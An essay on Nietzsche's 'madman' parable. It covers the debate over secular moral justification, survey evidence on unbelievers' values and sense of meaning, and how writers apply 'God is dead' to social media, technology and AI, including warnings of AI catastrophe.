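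The Oxford philosopher Derek Parfit was much more hopeful. He took the epigraph of *Reasons and Persons* (1984) from the last lines of section 343, where the horizon is free again and the ships can put out to sea. Nietzsche was celebrating the chance to question morality, but Parfit used the lines to celebrate the chance to get it right. At the end of the book, he argues that belief in God held back the free development of moral reasoning, and that many people had studied non-religious ethics systematically only since about 1960. He concludes that it is too early to say whether moral philosophers will come to agree, as mathematicians do, and that it is not irrational to have high hopes.

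In the National Humanities Center's *Moral Skepticism and Moral Disagreement* (2010), the philosopher Brian Leiter draws a gloomier lesson from Nietzsche. He thinks the most embarrassing fact about two thousand years of moral philosophy is that philosophers have reached no rational consensus on any basic question. In section 345, Nietzsche called it childish to infer from moral differences between peoples that no morality is binding. Leiter avoids this objection by appealing to disagreement among philosophers, who have had plenty of time to resolve it by argument.

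Parfit's appeal to the youth of secular ethics depends on what counts as secular. A discussion on the blog Leiter Reports (2009) took Aristotle as the test case. Aristotle says what happiness is without deciding whether the gods send it, and if that is enough to count as secular, secular ethics is very old. But he also measures human happiness against that of the gods, so if secular ethics must make no reference to the divine, it must be much younger. Even if Parfit is right that secular ethics is young, its youth gives a reason to wait but does not justify morality. Leiter's argument does not tie morality's lack of a foundation to the loss of belief in God. Religious moralists have disagreed for just as long, so if disagreement shows that morality lacks a foundation, it lacked one before anyone stopped believing in God.

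Nietzsche has therefore shown less than he claims. People who reject God but keep Christian morality need a justification that their grandparents didn't. For beliefs like equal worth, they have not yet found one that most philosophers accept, but Nietzsche has not shown that they can't find one.

### How unbelievers behave

The prediction about behaviour is easier to test. Ståhl (2021), in *The Amoral Atheist?*, surveyed believers and unbelievers about the moral values they endorsed. Two smaller studies covered 429 Americans, and two larger ones, with 4,193 people, compared the United States with Sweden, where unbelief is far more common. In both countries, unbelievers gave less support than believers to values that hold a group together, such as loyalty, respect for authority and purity. The two groups differed only slightly on fairness and on protecting people from harm. Unbelievers were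 also more likely to judge an action by its consequences.

People may endorse a value on a questionnaire without acting on it. To get closer to behaviour, Hofmann and colleagues (2014), in *Morality in Everyday Life*, sent prompts to the phones of 1,252 adults in the United States and Canada several times a day for three days. Each prompt asked whether the person had done, received, seen or heard of anything moral or immoral in the past hour. Religious people reported doing good and bad things about as often as non-religious people did. Both groups may have described their own conduct too favourably, but there is no obvious reason why unbelievers would have done so more.

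These results are evidence against the fear that people without God will do whatever they like, but much weaker evidence against Nietzsche, who expected something like them. In one notebook entry he wrote that whoever has let God go clings all the more strongly to morality. A bigger problem for him is that loyalty and obedience have weakened somewhat among unbelievers, while concern for the vulnerable, which he regarded as the most Christian part of morality, has hardly weakened.

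### Whether life loses its meaning

The evidence that religion matters for meaning is somewhat better. In *Residents of Poor Nations Have a Greater Sense of Meaning in Life Than Residents of Wealthy Nations*, Oishi and Diener (2014) used Gallup polls that asked about 140,000 people in 132 countries whether they felt their lives had an important purpose or meaning. People in rich countries were more satisfied with their lives, but people in poor countries were more likely to say their lives had meaning. Part of the reason was that poor countries were more religious, and this still held when Oishi and Diener allowed for education, fertility and individualism.

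VanderWeele and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern in the first results of the Global Flourishing Study, which follows more than 200,000 people in 22 countries. People who often attended religious services scored higher on a combined measure of flourishing that includes meaning and purpose. Neither study can show that losing faith takes meaning away, because countries differ in many ways besides religion, and people who attend services get company and routine as well as doctrine. Most people in rich countries also told Gallup that their lives had a purpose, so the collapse of meaning is far from general.

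A study of individuals is more directly relevant. In *What Do You Mean, "What Does It All Mean?"*, Speed, Coleman and Langston (2018) used the General Social Survey, a long-running poll of American adults, and found that atheists were no more likely to think that life serves no purpose. They were, however, more likely to say that people have to provide the meaning themselves.

Nietzsche would probably not have been surprised by this either, because he didn't think meaninglessness followed from the death of God. In the Lenzer Heide notes he says that one interpretation of existence has collapsed, and that because people took it for the only one, existence now seems to have no meaning at all. He makes the same point in another note about purpose, unity and truth. People had judged the world by these categories and found that they did not apply. That may be a reason to distrust the categories,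 but not to call the world worthless. So Nietzsche saw despair over meaning as a real stage that many people may go through, though he thought it rested on a bad inference.

### Whether the claim can fail

Nietzsche could still reply that these researchers, like the madman, have come too early. In the preface to *The Will to Power* he says that he is relating the history of the next two centuries, which would run until the 2080s. Swedish unbelievers grew up among laws, schools and families that Lutherans had shaped, so their decency could be part of what Nietzsche called the shadow of God.

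This reply is partly reasonable, since moral habits clearly can outlive the beliefs behind them. But if every moral commitment that survives counts as a shadow, a moral collapse would confirm Nietzsche's prediction and the absence of one could never refute it. To test the prediction, we need to say in advance what should change. If he is right, belief in equal worth and concern for the weak should fade with each generation after a family stops believing, even where life remains safe and prosperous. If the great-grandchildren of unbelievers hold these values as firmly as anyone, and teach them to their children without difficulty, the prediction will have failed. One-time surveys like Ståhl's can't show this, but surveys repeated over several generations could.

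The claim about justification can be assessed without settling any of this. People might behave well for a thousand years without having a good reason to, and a sound defence of equal worth would still be sound if everyone ignored it.

### The open sea and the revaluation of values

Section 343 ends cheerfully because Nietzsche thinks seekers of knowledge may once again take any risk. Two sections later he explains what they should risk, complaining that nobody has yet tested the value of "that most celebrated of all medicines, called morality". He argues that a morality could have grown out of an error and still be worth having, just as a medicine may help a patient who has foolish ideas about it. So he doesn't think he has refuted Christian morality by tracing it to a false belief. But without God, Christian morality is no longer exempt from the question of what it is worth, and revaluation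 is the work of answering that question.

In his notebooks, Nietzsche suggests that this would require people to live through nihilism first, because only then can they find out what their old values were really worth. They would also have to stop looking for replacements for God, such as conscience or reason, which he thinks people turn to so that they don't have to set a goal for themselves. He says that attempts to escape nihilism without revaluing the old values only make matters worse.

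Finally, they would need a standard for judging values. Nietzsche asks whether a value comes from strength and increases it, or comes from exhaustion and spreads it. By this test he rejects equal worth, which he thinks protects the weak and holds back exceptional people. But he has to justify his own standard too. He can't appeal to God's authority, and if he says that strength needs no authority behind it, George Eliot can say the same of compassion.

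Nietzsche's own practice suggests that inherited values can survive the test. Anderson includes truthfulness among the values Nietzsche promoted, alongside power, the affirmation of life, art and individuality. Nietzsche knew he had inherited truthfulness from Christianity, and he went on demanding it of himself and his readers. Someone who put equal worth to the same kind of test and decided to keep it for new reasons would be doing what he asked.

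## Uses of the parable for technological change and AI

Writers on technology often quote "God is dead" and leave out the madman who announces it. The few who use the story have to decide what corresponds to God, the killers and the crowd, which makes their claims easier to check.

### Writers who use the madman

Messerschmidt (2026) applies the parable to social media in *The Algorithm is the Death of God*, an essay in Sightings, an online publication on religion and public life. He starts with a cause of God's death that has little to do with science, people's growing freedom to choose their own values. In the nineteenth century, democracy, a mass press and new pleasures to buy expanded this freedom, and historians showed people the customs of other times and places to choose from. Shared values broke up, and Messerschmidt thinks that values in general weakened as a result.

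In Nietzsche's time this was a side effect of other changes, but Messerschmidt argues that social media companies now use it to organise people. The algorithm that selects posts detects words such as "woke", "toxic" and "privilege" and steers users towards others who use them. Users then see these words constantly and face group pressure to keep using them. Nearly all the words describe opponents. Messerschmidt thinks people still largely agree about what is good in life but quarrel over what keeps them from it, so they post more about "globalist" enemies than about happiness or peace. An egalitarian, for example, ends up talking more about disgust with the privileged than about what equality could make possible. He calls the result "anti-values" because people learn from them only whom to hate.

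The madman, by contrast, can hold a funeral for God because he remembers what divinity and value were. Messerschmidt fears that the algorithm will destroy this memory. He ends by applying the accusation "you and I" to everyone who submits to the algorithm.

Messerschmidt is right that mourning requires memory, but his essay gives a reason to doubt that the memory is disappearing. If people still agree about the good things in life, they haven't forgotten them, and people who didn't care about equality would have little reason to be disgusted by privilege. He also thinks Nietzsche did not foresee anti-values, but in *On the Genealogy of Morality* Nietzsche describes a morality in which the weak first call their masters evil and then conclude that they themselves are good. Nietzsche thought this morality was thousands of years old, so social media may have sped up an old habit.

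A commenter on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, applies the parable to technologists in a thread reproduced by frontpage. The commenter guesses that Nietzsche would have seen capitalists, industrialists and technology idealists much as the madman saw his listeners in the market place, as people refusing to face reality.

### Writers who borrow only "God is dead"

The thread was about *Why Nietzsche Matters in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, a post on the website of *Communications of the ACM*, the magazine of a large society of computer scientists. According to the passages that commenters quote on frontpage, the author believes algorithms now make choices about risk, fairness and worth that people used to settle through social norms and public debate. The author compares this with the loss of shared ethical meaning that Nietzsche saw in Europe. The author also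 says that AI threatens millions of jobs and that people who rely on it often feel lonely, and proposes a remedy that combines Nietzsche's "call for inner autonomy" with "systemic awareness".

Most of the commenters disliked the post. One reduced it to the advice to make your own purpose because AI threatens your livelihood. Another, who had studied Nietzsche at university, objected to an "entrepreneurial" rebranding of a philosopher who wrote for very few readers and would not have cared about people losing jobs to robots. Several suspected that a language model had written the post, partly because some references were unrelated to the claims they were cited for. The magazine's editor-in-chief, James Larus, replied that his staff had made only a few cursory checks and had not reviewed or edited the post.

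The complaint about career advice seems fair. Nietzsche wanted people to ask whether compassion and equality deserve their standing, a much less comfortable task than finding a new purpose after a layoff. But another commenter made the stronger objection that people who oppose AI systems because they escape democratic control are not lost among "fragmented norms", since they know what they value. The author therefore relies on values whose foundations have supposedly gone.

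Upstate Weekly News' *AI Is a Mirror, Not a Mind*, a sympathetic reply, attributes less to AI. It argues that the old sources of meaning were already failing and that AI is "finishing the job" by taking over the roles and skills that gave people an identity. People must now find their identity in the actions and habits they keep returning to. This may be good advice, but a person can return to a bad habit for a lifetime, and the article leaves out Nietzsche's question about what those habits are worth.

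Other writers disagree about AI's role in the parable. The Tech Margin, a newsletter, casts human intelligence as God, the authority that AI is now bringing down. *Machina Deus*, a blog post from Continuations, casts AI as the new god. It argues that people still want a god to rule them and now hope that AI will cool the planet, make them immortal and bring peace. It finds the same longing beneath the numbers and footnotes of *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay by Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic. "God is dead" fits both versions equally well, so the phrase does little to support either.

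### Technology and nihilism

Heidegger had already argued that people who put something else in God's place remain within nihilism. His essay *The Question Concerning Technology* describes modern technology as, above all, a way of seeing things as stock to be used. A river becomes a supply of electric power, a forest a supply of timber, and people begin to speak of themselves as human resources. This continues his criticism of Nietzsche's account of values, because things are again valued only for their use. Technology can therefore prolong nihilism even if every machine works as intended and nobody misuses it. Better control over the machines would not help, because the wish to control everything is part of the problem.

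Thomson (2025), in *Heidegger on Technology's Danger and Promise in the Age of AI*, applies this thinking to gene editing and chatbots. He finds it strange that technology has changed people's lives so obviously while hardly anyone can explain how it is changing them or where it is leading. He also uses Heidegger's distinction between fear, which has an object, such as an approaching bear, and anxiety, which has none. Anxiety comes from no longer feeling at home in a world where people used to feel more at home, even if they were mistaken. Thomson wants people to step back, at least briefly, from the demand to act at once, so they can think about what this anxiety reveals.

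The advice is sensible for anxiety but riskier for fear, because some dangers need a quick response. Thomson himself says that the nuclear arms race led countries to a fairly simple answer, never to use the weapons again, but that they have no comparable agreement about the newest technologies. Heidegger's account offers little help in reaching one, because if technology as a whole is a way of seeing the world as stock, it is hard to say why people should welcome one machine and ban another.

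In The Irish Times' *Why Nietzsche wouldn't go near social media*, the philosopher Nolen Gertz warns that technology is turning people into "passive nihilists", Nietzsche's term for people who no longer have the strength to set themselves goals. Gertz's book *Nihilism and Technology* (2018) builds on a list in the *Genealogy* of the ways priests soothed people who suffered from life. The priests taught them to dull their feelings, keep busy with routine, enjoy small pleasures, join the herd and work themselves into outbursts of emotion. Gertz finds modern equivalents for all of these, including streaming video, fitness trackers and online outrage. These technologies and habits make emptiness easier to bear, so people have less reason to ask where it comes from.

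Gertz doesn't think people have to stay in this condition. In a passage from his conclusion that a commenter quotes on frontpage, he describes an endless cycle in which people are never satisfied with how much "better" technology has made them. Eventually they may ask what "better" means and what it is for, and this questioning could clear the way for new values. His account is plausible for someone who can't put their phone down, but less convincing for someone who watches a film after work because they are tired. Gertz would need to know why people use technology, as well as how much, to tell the two apart.

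*AGI, All Too Human* (Branston, 2023), a master's thesis in sociology, is similarly suspicious of the people who want to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that could do any intellectual work a human can. Branston traces the project to drives that came from Plato and Christianity. He argues that people who are unwilling to take full responsibility for their own fate want something higher to take it from them. He therefore sees AGI as a symptom of nihilism, and looks to the overman for an answer.

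Branston's argument would explain why some people talk about AI as a saviour. It explains less about engineers who work for money or out of interest in the problem, and it would be stronger if he could show that their motives are religious too. A wish for AI to cure diseases isn't religious merely because people used to pray for cures.

### Near uses: the last man, the overman and becoming God

Some writers on AI take other ideas from Nietzsche that are easy to confuse with the parable. In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen calls for faster technological development and writes, "Our enemy is Friedrich Nietzsche's Last Man." The last man wants only comfort, and Andreessen applies the name to regulators, experts and academics. He contrasts them with "technological supermen", people he says machines will make more intelligent.

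In *Superhuman Fantasies*, an essay for the magazine The Point, Low (2026) answers that these supermen would themselves be last men. Andreessen and his allies dream of a life without suffering or threats, while Nietzsche imagined someone for whom suffering was no objection to life. Low also points out that Andreessen defends markets because they divert people who might raise armies into "peacefully productive pursuits", an aim that is hard to reconcile with the ideal of the superman. Low is right about Nietzsche, but endless growth isn't quite the same as comfort. "Last man" has also become an insult that each side can use against the other, and one Hacker News commenter even applied it to the site's own users.

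Big Think raises the possibility that the overman was a vision of AI. This is hard to reconcile with Zarathustra's speech, because he asks his listeners what they have done to overcome the human being, and they could not answer by pointing to a machine that had surpassed them.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith quotes Nietzsche on power in an essay about "becoming God". The phrase recalls the madman's question of whether God's killers must become gods, but the madman doesn't mention power.

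### Testing the analogy

In the parable, God dies because the people who took their bearings from him can no longer believe in him. Work is one candidate for God's role when the parable is applied to AI. A philosophy professor writing in Life & Letters (2026), a University of Texas magazine, describes regular fits of dread that everyone may soon lose their job, and wonders whether this would mean an irreparable loss of value in human life. It might, but people would still believe work was worth doing and be unable to get it. This is closer to what Reginster calls despair than to the madman's disorientation. Human intelligence raises a similar difficulty, since a machine can surpass it without showing that it was an illusion. Messerschmidt instead puts shared values in God's place, which fits better because values can lose their authority much as God did.

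The madman also tells his listeners, "All of us are his murderers." People who warn about AI more often accuse somebody else. *Yes They Want to Kill Us* (Solnit, 2026) quotes Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and accused it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". Here "we" are the possible victims. Messerschmidt can keep the madman's "you and I" because social media depends on its users' posts and attention, though most users had no say in how the algorithm works.

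The analogy is weakest on what the listeners already accept. Coxon wrote that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Some readers suggested that this was a publicity stunt, a reaction Solnit connects with a deep distrust of the industry. Mudd's *The sirens of the AI apocalypse* describes a public faced with two incompatible visions, a Silicon Valley utopia and a disaster beyond comprehension. People who can't tell which is coming disagree about the facts, whereas the madman's listeners already agree with him that there is no God but fail to see what follows.

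Kierkegaard told a story that suits such warnings better, and Joseph Ratzinger, the future Pope Benedict XVI, retold it. A circus tent catches fire, and a clown runs to warn a nearby village before the fire spreads. The villagers think he is joking, and the more he insists, the more they laugh. The Nanovic Institute's *The Apocalypse of God* compares the clown with the madman but notes that they serve very different purposes. The villagers doubt a fact they could check by walking to the circus. Solnit compares Coxon's warning to a fire alarm.

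The clown also arrives in time to save the village. The madman reports a killing that has already happened but that people have not yet heard about, so he asks about comfort and atonement, never about prevention. Philosophy Now's *Don't Look Up* retells the parable in a review of the film of the same name. In the film, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Movie Review*, scientists discover that a comet will hit the earth in six months, and the President says she will get around to it later. The scientists are ignored, as the madman is, but people might still stop the comet, as they might the catastrophe that Coxon fears.

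The madman's line "I have come too early" raises a different problem, because anyone who is ignored can say it. A false prophet can take laughter as further proof of being ahead of the times. Laughter doesn't show that a warning is false either, so it makes more sense to ask what would prove the speaker wrong, and by when. Coxon at least mentions the end of the decade, while the madman gives no date. But Coxon says only that AI "could" kill everyone, and that claim might have been reasonable even if everyone survives.

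The analogy still fits people who accept a technological change and expect the rest of life to go on much as before. The Texas professor has such people in mind when complaining that leading figures in AI tell everyone there is nothing to fear. Amodei, for example, suggests that hunter-gatherers might have thought life without hunting would be meaningless. He and the professor can agree that machines may take over most work and still disagree about what that would do to people. Unlike the crowd in the market place, Amodei offers an answer, and Nietzsche might have accepted part of it, since he didn't think that losing one meaning ruled out finding another. But people who have found a new purpose once may not do so again, and the hunter-gatherers' descendants had many generations to find theirs.

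Thomson observes that people can see technology changing their lives without understanding the change. This also fits the parable, in which the event has already happened but people have not yet understood it. Messerschmidt's essay fits for the same reason. Most people who use social media know that an algorithm chooses what they see, but few have asked whether it has changed what they mean by having values.
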